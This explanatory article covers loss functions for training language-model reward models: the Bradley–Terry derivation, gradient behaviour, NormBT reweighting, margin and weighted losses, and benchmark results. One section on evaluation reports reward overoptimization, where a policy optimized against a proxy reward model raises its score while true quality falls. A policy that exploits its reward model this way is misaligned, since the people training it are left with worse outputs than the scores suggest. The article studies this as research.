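# Loss functions and regularization for training language-model reward models

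## What is a reward model and how is it normally trained?

A reward model is a language model with an output layer that gives a single score to a prompt and response. To produce its training data, a person, or sometimes another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is then trained to score the chosen response higher than the other. If it also ranks responses correctly in new comparisons, its scores can be used in place of human judgment where asking a person every time would cost too much.

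Reward models became common through their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic process in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the instruction-following model, now called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. Reward models matter most where no such check exists, such as when judging whether an explanation is clear.

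*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses for reward models, including filtering training data and getting better answers from a finished model. To filter data, a developer scores candidate examples and keeps the best. To improve answers, the developer can use best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, so developers can also use it to test a reward model without spending compute on training a policy.

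### How developers build one

The starting point is a pretrained language model, usually one that has already had some instruction training. Such a model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an internal vector for each, the hidden state. Its last layer normally converts a hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a reward head, a small linear layer with a single output:

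score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the response, w is a learned weight vector of the same length as h, and b is a constant that some implementations omit. The score uses the last token because these models process text from left to right, so only that token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and response.

The reward head has no useful weights at first. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) started its head from random values. Training often changes the large network underneath as well as the head. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adjusted every parameter of its reward model.

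Lambert's chapter *Reward Modeling* distinguishes standard reward models from outcome reward models, which predict at each token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models, which grade each step in a chain of reasoning. These two other kinds learn from right-or-wrong labels on single responses, so they don't need preference pairs or a pairwise loss.

### Deriving the Bradley–Terry loss

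A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It doesn't specify what score either response should have, so training needs a rule that turns the two responses' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose that every item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and that the probability of i winning a comparison against j is its share of their combined strength:

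P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. Strengths have to be positive, whereas a linear layer can output any number, so the next step is to write each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), where the score rᵢ may be negative:

P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(rᵢ) leaves

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

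where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. For a preference pair, write Δ for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The predicted probability of the choice that the annotator actually made is then σ(Δ).

The rest is maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of picking the parameters under which the observed data were most probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(Δ) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns a quantity to maximize into one to minimize. Each pair contributes

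loss = −log σ(Δ)

and training minimizes the average over the dataset. This is the Bradley–Terry loss. Substituting the definition of σ gives log(1 + exp(−Δ)), which some papers print instead and which programmers know as the softplus function of −Δ. The two expressions are equal for every Δ.

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, their strengths are exp(1.2) ≈ 3.32 and exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49, so the chosen response should win with probability 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) ≈ 0.69. The score difference gives the same answer, since Δ = 0.8 and σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the annotator had picked the other response, Δ would be −0.8 and the loss would be about 1.17.

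| Score difference Δ | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give exactly the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. This means the data don't determine where zero lies, and developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written summaries in their dataset had an average score of zero.

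### What the model assumes

The derivation used several assumptions, and most of the alternative losses come from dropping one of them.

The first assumption is that a single score per response is enough. Scores rank all the responses to a prompt in one order, so the model cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It can treat opposite tastes in two groups of annotators only as noise. The independence assumption is also doubtful when several pairs share a prompt or a response. The formula does not allow for ties, since the two probabilities add up to one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, handled ties by recording "equally good" as half a win for each side, and discarded pairs that the annotator could not compare.

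The last assumption is about the distribution of the random error in how an annotator perceives each response's quality. The annotator picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. If the errors are Gaussian, the result is L. L. Thurstone's older model, from 1927, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve. In practice this choice matters little for close pairs, because the two curves nearly coincide in the middle once their scales match. They differ only in the tails, where the logistic curve gives a higher probability that the annotator will pick the much worse response.

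A more serious simplification is the assumption that the noise is equally large everywhere. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general version in which each response has its own variance, measuring how hard it is to judge, and points out that common practice sets all these variances to one. Sun compares this to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Preference data is also sparser than chess data. A chess federation has far more games than players, so each player's rating rests on many results. Preference datasets contain a similar number of responses and comparisons, and many responses appear only once. The reward model can score these responses sensibly only by generalizing from other text.

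### From paired comparisons to InstructGPT

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a statistical method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Elo chess ratings use the same idea, that the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning.

Christiano and colleagues brought this approach into deep reinforcement learning. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and of agents playing Atari games. A neural network predicted a reward for each moment, and the sum over a clip was its score in the exponential formula above. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

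Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models that summarize Reddit posts. They gave reward models much of their present form by adding a linear head to a fine-tuned language model and training it on pairs of summaries with the loss −log σ(Δ). Human judges preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

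Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended the method to a wide range of instructions and introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the loss included every pair from each ranking. Although the largest policy had 175 billion parameters, the reward model had only 6 billion, partly because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

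The core method has changed little since then. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still used a scalar head, the same pairwise loss and a single pass through the training data.

### How researchers measure a reward model

A change to the loss can make a reward model better at predicting comparisons without improving the policy trained with it, so the reward model and the policy need to be evaluated separately.

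The simplest metric is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing scores 50%, and the practical maximum is well below 100% because annotators disagree. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all the disagreement comes from pairs on which labelers choose at random, no model can beat about 73% on such labels. If it is spread evenly over all pairs, a model that always sides with the majority could reach about 84%. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.4% for reward models tested on labelers whose judgments were in the training data, and 69.6% on labelers they had left out. Because the maximum is so low, a one-point gain is a larger share of the possible improvement than it would be if 100% were reachable. Accuracy also ignores the size of the score difference Δ, so a pair won by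 0.01 counts as much as a pair won by 5.

Out-of-distribution accuracy is the same measure on prompts or responses from sources not used in training. Reward models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries agreed with labelers on summaries of news articles 62.4% of the time at 1.3 billion parameters and 66.5% at 6.7 billion. Labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time on that task, so the larger model lost almost no accuracy on news articles.

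Public benchmarks make this kind of test comparable across reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, were dissatisfied with existing test sets, where disagreement among annotators capped accuracy at 60 to 70%. They assembled 2,985 pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can verify, such as a bug in the other response's code. The pairs fall into four sections:

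- Chat, which has fairly easy comparisons of open-ended answers.
- Chat Hard, which has trick questions and subtly wrong answers that look good.
- Safety, which covers refusing dangerous requests and also answering harmless ones that contain alarming words.
- Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code.

A fifth section, Prior Sets, averages accuracy on the older test sets and counts half as much as each of the others.

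RewardBench 2 is harder than the first version, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The sections are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. In every section except ties, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and a reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct one highest, so random guessing would score 25%. Prompts in the ties section have several equally right answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less for outside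 developers' models than for their own, which they took as a sign that those developers had tuned their models to the first version. Researchers still use both benchmarks. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which studies written guidance for language-model judges, reports results on each.

High benchmark accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. Frick and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among the top reward models. The direct test is to optimize a policy against the reward model's scores and see whether its responses improve, but that takes many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a larger "gold" reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model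 to label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

Best-of-n suits such experiments because its strength has an exact formula. Strength is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from the policy's original distribution. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

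As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is an example of overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps improving while true quality stalls or declines. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and any further selection makes the responses worse. By this measure, a better reward model has a higher peak gold score.

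A gold model is itself a language model, so its labels may be easier for another language model to learn than human labels. In the original experiments, its labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels. Aouad and colleagues, who used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, ran a second version with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the rise and fall with human judges, so it is not an artifact of using a gold model. In their experiments, light optimization improved the summaries, heavier optimization made them worse, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preference.

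## What does the Bradley–Terry loss push the scores to do?

Gradient descent adjusts a reward model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. How strongly one preference pair affects a step depends partly on the slope of the loss at the pair's current score difference Δ. Differentiating log(1 + exp(−Δ)) gives

d loss / dΔ = −exp(−Δ) / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = −(1 − σ(Δ))

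The slope is negative, so a larger Δ always lowers the loss. Its size, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability that the reward model gave to the rejected response being preferred. Each gradient step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down by equal amounts, in proportion to that probability.

| Score difference Δ | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Size of the gradient |
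|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

A pair that the model misorders by 3 points produces a gradient on the scores about 20 times as large as a pair it orders correctly by 3 points. A pair with nearly equal scores produces about half the maximum gradient. As the model learns the easy pairs, they contribute less to the average gradient, and training concentrates on pairs that are still close or in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn crude preferences about refusals or format but not subtle truthfulness. One reason may be that such pairs produce little gradient once the model separates their scores by a few points.

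The same weighting makes labeling mistakes more harmful. If an annotator chose the wrong response and the model confidently prefers the right one, that pair gets nearly the largest possible gradient. But the gradient with respect to Δ never exceeds 1 in magnitude, whereas under a squared error it would keep growing with the size of the mistake.

### Repeated judgments give log-odds

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, A and B, and a share q of them prefer A. If Δ is A's score minus B's, the average loss over their votes is

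−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(Δ))

Votes for A push Δ up with strength q(1 − σ(Δ)), and votes for B push it down with strength (1 − q)σ(Δ). The slope of the average loss is therefore σ(Δ) − q, which is zero only when σ(Δ) = q. Solving for Δ gives

Δ = log(q / (1 − q))

which is the log-odds of preferring A. If three annotators in four prefer A, the best Δ is log 3, or about 1.10. At 90% agreement it is 2.20, and at 99% it is 4.60.

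*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) restates this result: minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the human labels and the model's predicted probabilities. The average loss is this divergence plus the entropy of the labels, which the scores cannot change. When q = 0.75, the entropy is about 0.56, so a training loss far below 0.56 would mean that the model had fitted individual votes instead of the rate.

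Log-odds change faster as a probability nears 0% or 100%. Moving from 50% to 51% agreement adds 0.04 to Δ, but moving from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, so a small error in estimating a lopsided preference becomes a large error in Δ. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

The stretching also affects what a policy learns from the scores. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), preferences among three responses fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2. A policy that gives the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third has an average score of 0.73, higher than the third response's 0.69, but it beats the third response in only 49.5% of comparisons. Maximizing the average score and maximizing the chance of winning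 can therefore favor different policies, even when the reward model is exactly right. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* describes replacing pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards as one of two important approximations behind RLHF.

### One label per pair gives no finite answer

Most preference datasets have a single label for each pair, so the observed q is always 1 and its log-odds are infinite. A very simple model would still give sensible values of Δ. For example, a model whose only input was the difference in length between the two responses would have to give the same Δ to every pair with the same difference. The best Δ would then reflect how often the longer response won, as if those pairs were repeated votes on a single pair. A network with billions of parameters can distinguish almost any two pairs, so it can fit each label separately.

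*From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. The training data is called separable if some setting of the weights orders every pair correctly. Multiplying all the scores from such a setting by a constant greater than 1 keeps every pair in the right order but lowers the loss. If every Δ starts at 1, the loss is 0.313. Doubling the scores cuts it to 0.127, and multiplying the original scores by eight cuts it to 0.0003. The loss approaches zero as the scores grow but never reaches it.

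In a simplified calculation, the score difference Δ for one pair is a free number that starts at 0 and follows gradient descent in very small steps. Δ reaches about 2.2 after 10 units of training (number of steps times step size), 4.6 after 100, and 6.9 after 1,000. As log-odds, these values correspond to 90%, 99% and 99.9% agreement, even though the only evidence is one vote. A large score difference on a training pair can therefore come from strong evidence or just from long training.

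Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, as the scores of a linear model grow, its weight vector also gradually turns toward the max-margin direction, the one that makes the smallest Δ in the training set as large as possible for a weight vector of fixed length. Late in training, the pairs with the smallest Δ have by far the largest slopes, so they determine where the vector turns. The turning is very slow, and it can keep improving accuracy on held-out data even while the loss there rises, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the loss also penalizes overconfidence on the pairs the model gets wrong.

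In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied this result to reward models. They proved that a reward head converges to the max-margin direction if the hidden states stay fixed, the training responses are one token long and the data is separable. They also ran a small experiment in which they trained the whole network. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with four handwritten agreements as the chosen responses and four disagreements as the rejected ones. The trained reward models ranked all pairs of paraphrased responses correctly. The max-margin direction did too when the starting model was instruction-tuned, and it ranked about 97% of pairs correctly for base models. Agreement and disagreement are easy to tell apart, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler preferences.

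The evidence is less direct for whole networks. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning research methods, cites an extension of the theorem to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. Language models don't fit that definition exactly. In small image classifiers, margins continued to grow after the training error had reached zero.

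Some researchers change the loss so that its minimum is at finite scores. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL penalty whose opposing gradient grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches 1. The finite optimum stops the scores from diverging, but they can still rank responses wrongly, so the paper's claim that this guarantees against overoptimization is too strong.

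### From the score to the hidden states

Because score = w · h + b, the score difference is

Δ = w · (h_c − h_r)

where h_c and h_r are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. The constant b cancels, so this loss never changes it. The remaining gradients are

- for the reward head's weights w: −(1 − σ(Δ)) (h_c − h_r)
- for the chosen hidden state: −(1 − σ(Δ)) w
- for the rejected hidden state: +(1 − σ(Δ)) w

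A training step therefore turns w toward the difference between the two hidden states and pushes those hidden states apart along w. Either change can raise Δ. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 reward models on 51,200 preference pairs. The length of w stayed close to its starting value of 1, while the average distance between chosen and rejected hidden states grew steadily in the two 3-billion-parameter models they tracked. So most of the growth in scores came from the network underneath the head.

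A step on one pair changes the scores of other responses too. Razin and colleagues derived the effect for a model whose hidden states stay fixed. With learning rate η, the score of an unrelated response with hidden state h changes by

η (1 − σ(Δ)) h · (h_c − h_r)

A training step on one comparison also raises the score of any other response whose hidden state aligns better with that of the chosen response (h_c) than with that of the rejected one (h_r). This lets a reward model score responses it has never seen, and it makes the result depend heavily on what the pretrained network already represents. If h_c and h_r differ mainly in length or tone, the step rewards length or tone in every response.

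### Pairs with similar hidden states get weak updates

The gradient for w is a vector with length

(1 − σ(Δ)) × ‖h_c − h_r‖

where the second factor is the distance between the two hidden states. Suppose the model misorders two pairs equally, with Δ = −1, but their hidden states are 2 units apart in one pair and 20 in the other. The gradients have lengths 1.5 and 14.6. Even a correctly ordered pair with Δ = 1 and a distance of 20 gets a gradient of 5.4, more than three times that of the misordered pair whose responses look alike.

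Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, argue that this "representation distance" distorts training. Their formula is exact for the reward head, but for the network underneath they derive only an upper bound, assuming that similar hidden states change similarly when the weights change. Intuitively, the loss pushes the two hidden states in opposite directions, and if the responses are nearly identical, the effects on the shared weights nearly cancel.

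In a check on RewardBench pairs, gradients grew with distance among pairs with nearly the same Δ. The Reasoning section had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients, since a correct program and a faulty one can be almost the same text. In one example, two Go functions are meant to find the largest prime factor of n, but the faulty one tests whether n is prime instead of the candidate factor j. A safety pair, such as a refusal and a dangerous answer, is much easier to separate.

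Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / ‖h_c − h_r‖

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Here μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches, which keeps the typical weight near 1 as the hidden states spread out. The training code treats the weight as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise the network could lower the loss simply by moving hidden states apart and shrinking the weight.

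Xie and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for the standard loss, then trained two small models for one epoch on each of two datasets with 80,000 pairs. The table shows the models' RewardBench accuracies in percent.

| Starting model | Training data | Reasoning, standard → NormBT | Average, standard → NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.4 → 80.7 | 72.3 → 73.6 |
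| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7 → 76.9 | 74.7 → 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B | Skywork | 77.5 → 80.7 | 78.6 → 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 67.1 → 74.6 | 80.3 → 81.5 |

(The paper prints 75.24 for the standard Llama average on Unified-Feedback, but the four section scores average 74.70.)

Most of the improvement is in Reasoning, as the analysis predicts. Across five random seeds, with half the Unified-Feedback data, Reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2 points (±2.1), while Safety accuracy barely changed. Gains on other benchmarks were uneven. A NormBT model scored 34.2% on RewardBench 2, against 30.1% for the baseline, but the gain was only from 50.8% to 51.3% on the benchmark that Frick and colleagues designed to predict RLHF results.

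NormBT also did better in best-of-n selection with up to 402 responses per prompt, as scored by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, which also supplied the reward models' training pairs, so it probably shares some of their biases. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

Several details limit how far the result generalizes. Gradient clipping alone, which caps the size of each update, achieved about half of NormBT's gain, raising Gemma's Reasoning score to 78.0. Without its running average, NormBT scored 65.0, far below the standard loss. All the runs used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas most language-model training uses Adam or a variant, which rescales updates separately for each parameter. This rescaling could change how much the imbalance between pairs in a batch matters, although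 it doesn't equalize them.

There is also a case for not adjusting small-distance pairs. Some contain a decisive error that the model has not yet learned to detect, but others are near-duplicates whose labels are effectively random. NormBT strengthens the training signal from both kinds. Xie and colleagues used curated data without tied ratings, and they caution that noisier datasets may need more care.

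### What the loss leaves open

NormBT changes how much each pair contributes, but not the Δ that minimizes that pair's own loss. For a pair with repeated votes, that Δ is still their log-odds, and for a pair with one label it is still infinite. In practice, the learning rate, the number of epochs and any regularization determine how large the scores become. Soft labels make the best Δ finite. With a target of 0.9 instead of 1, Δ should settle at about 2.2.

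The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. A response that scores 5 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores −5 on another. A penalty that pulls scores toward zero can set the overall level of each prompt's scores.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the final hidden state always points along w, the weight vector of the reward head. The weight updates can also change other information in the hidden state as a side effect, including knowledge from pretraining that would help on unfamiliar text. Auxiliary losses are designed to preserve some of this information. Each label records only which response was preferred, so a trivial stylistic preference counts the same as the rejection of a dangerous answer unless the developer adds a margin or a weight.

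## Should the loss use how strongly one response was preferred?

Annotators often rate how much better the preferred response is, with options such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better". The plain Bradley–Terry loss doesn't use these ratings, but developers have tried two ways to include them. Both turn the rating into a number m, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better".

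One option is to subtract m from the score difference inside the logistic function, as a margin:

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

The other is to leave Δ alone and multiply the whole loss by m, as a weight:

weighted loss = −m log σ(Δ)

A weight of 3 has the same average effect as putting three copies of the pair in the dataset.

### How the two losses behave

The table compares the losses on pairs that the model already orders correctly. The size of each gradient with respect to Δ is in parentheses.

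| Score difference Δ | Label m | Plain loss | Margin loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 (0.27) | 0.693 (0.50) | 0.313 (0.27) |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 (0.27) | 2.127 (0.88) | 0.940 (0.81) |
| 3 | 1 | 0.049 (0.05) | 0.127 (0.12) | 0.049 (0.05) |
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 (0.05) | 0.693 (0.50) | 0.146 (0.14) |

The margin loss keeps penalizing pairs that the model ranks correctly. When a "much better" response wins by 3 points, its margin loss is 0.693, the same as the plain loss for a pair with equal scores. When it wins by only 1 point, the gradient is 0.88, the same as for a "slightly better" pair that the model gets wrong by 1 point, because Δ − m is −2 in both cases.

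The loss keeps falling after Δ passes the margin m, whereas a hinge loss would stop falling there. A pair with a single label therefore still has no finite best Δ.

In absolute terms, a weight increases the gradient most on the model's worst mistakes, while a margin increases it most on pairs the model orders correctly by less than m. A weight of 3 triples the gradient on every pair. A margin of 3 raises it only from 0.953 to 0.998 on a pair the model gets wrong by 3 points, because the gradient of the margin loss can't exceed 1. Once Δ is well above m, the margin loss is close to exp(m) × exp(−Δ), so the same margin acts like a weight of about 20.

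Weights and margins also treat repeated votes differently. If three in four annotators prefer response A and all give the same strength, the weighted loss is still minimized at the log-odds, Δ = 1.10. A margin of 1 on every vote moves the minimum to about 1.78, which would correspond to 86% agreement, so σ(Δ) no longer estimates how often people prefer A. Weights change the minimum only when the strengths differ. For example, three "slightly better" votes for A and one "much better" vote for B cancel out under weights of 1 and 3, so the best Δ is zero. A developer who cares more about large differences in quality than about the number of votes might want that result.

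### Meta's margin experiment

Meta used a margin when it built its Llama 2 chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and marked the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" (*Llama 2*, 2023). Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

It tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness model. From the strongest label to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows held-out accuracy in percent.

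| Strength of preference | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The largest gain, 1.6 points, came on pairs with the strongest labels, where the margin adds the most gradient. The average rose by only about half a point, and the large margins did slightly worse than no margin on the closest pairs. The table gives one number per setting and no error ranges, so the smaller differences could be noise. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, but the experiment measured only the reward model.

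Margins also pushed test-set scores toward the extremes and split them into two groups, more sharply with the larger margins, as one would expect from a loss that keeps widening the score gap between responses already ranked correctly. Meta saw this as a possible problem for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used, which can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

Meta removed the margin for Llama 3. According to Lambert, the team saw diminishing improvements after scaling, and the use of preference strength has not become standard practice elsewhere. One possible reason is that the margin affected a shrinking share of the Llama 2 preference data. As the chat model improved over 14 weekly batches of annotation, the share of "significantly better" labels dropped and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels, which give a margin of zero, rose sharply.

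### Comparing the losses on the same data

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced the weighted loss, called Scaled Bradley–Terry, in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and compared it with the plain and margin losses. Three to five annotators labeled most pairs. They were to use "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of taste, and "much better" for significant differences, such as one correct answer and one incorrect answer. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid.

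For each pair, the researchers took the three most similar labels, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those three labels were far apart, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of that rise is automatic, since removing outlying labels makes the remaining ones agree more.

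All the reward models were based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some runs started directly from that model (the paper calls this training from scratch). Others started from a rating model, already trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings of each response from 0 to 4. Bradley–Terry training lasted one epoch, or about 53 updates. The table gives RewardBench accuracies in percent, and the average is over the four main sections.

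| Starting model | Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rating model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
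| Rating model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rating model | Weighted | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The weighted loss scored highest from both starting points, beating the plain loss by 1.2 and 1.0 points. The margin loss tied with the plain loss from one starting point and beat it by 0.3 points from the other. The rating model had scored 93.0 before any Bradley–Terry training, and only the weighted loss improved on that score.

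These are small differences between single runs. The researchers tried three learning rates for each loss and reported the best result, which is fairer than using one rate for all. But when training from scratch, the plain loss did best at the highest rate they tried, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap. They also chose among saved checkpoints by RewardBench score, which tends to inflate every number in the table. They later removed 42 prompts that shared wording with RewardBench, less than half a percent of the data, and retrained the best model. Its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a larger change than the margin's 0.3-point gain. Keeping the pairs with widely spread labels lowered the score to 92.7, so cleaning the data mattered about as much as choosing the loss.

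Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin could lead the model away from predictions it already gets right, because it assigns a high loss to correct pairs. The gradient on a correct pair always pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's, so any harm would have to come through its effect on other pairs. Wang and colleagues also expect weights to reduce the influence of annotation errors, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which get the lowest weight. However, a mistaken "much better" label counts three times.

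*Skywork-Reward* (2024) offers some evidence in the other direction. It compared several losses for its own models and found that plain Bradley–Terry gave the best balance across the four RewardBench sections.

### Ratings or comparisons?

Wang and colleagues used the same data to compare Bradley–Terry training with regression, which trains a model to predict each response's rating by minimizing the squared error. Earlier comparisons had used different prompts and responses, or had converted one kind of label into the other. For this dataset, annotators rated each response and also compared the two responses directly.

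Regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, compared with 92.7 for the weighted loss from scratch and 91.5 for the plain loss. The researchers concluded that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little if the loss uses all the information in the labels. The comparison was not fully controlled, since the regression models trained for two epochs and used about three times as much compute.

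Ratings and comparisons also contain partly different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A model initialized from the rating model scored 93.7 after training on the direct comparisons, but only 92.9 after weighted training on pairs derived from the ratings. The order of training also mattered, since regression after weighted Bradley–Terry training scored 92.2, below regression alone.

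These scores do not show which loss leads to a better policy. The researchers trained policies with reinforcement learning, but never against a reward model trained with the plain or margin loss. They compared policies trained with all three losses only in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9. The 95% confidence intervals extended about 3 points either way, so these differences are too small to show which loss is better.

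### Is "much better" a distance?

The main objection to both losses is that they do arithmetic on ordered categories. "Much better" indicates a stronger preference than "slightly better", but not necessarily one that is three times as strong.

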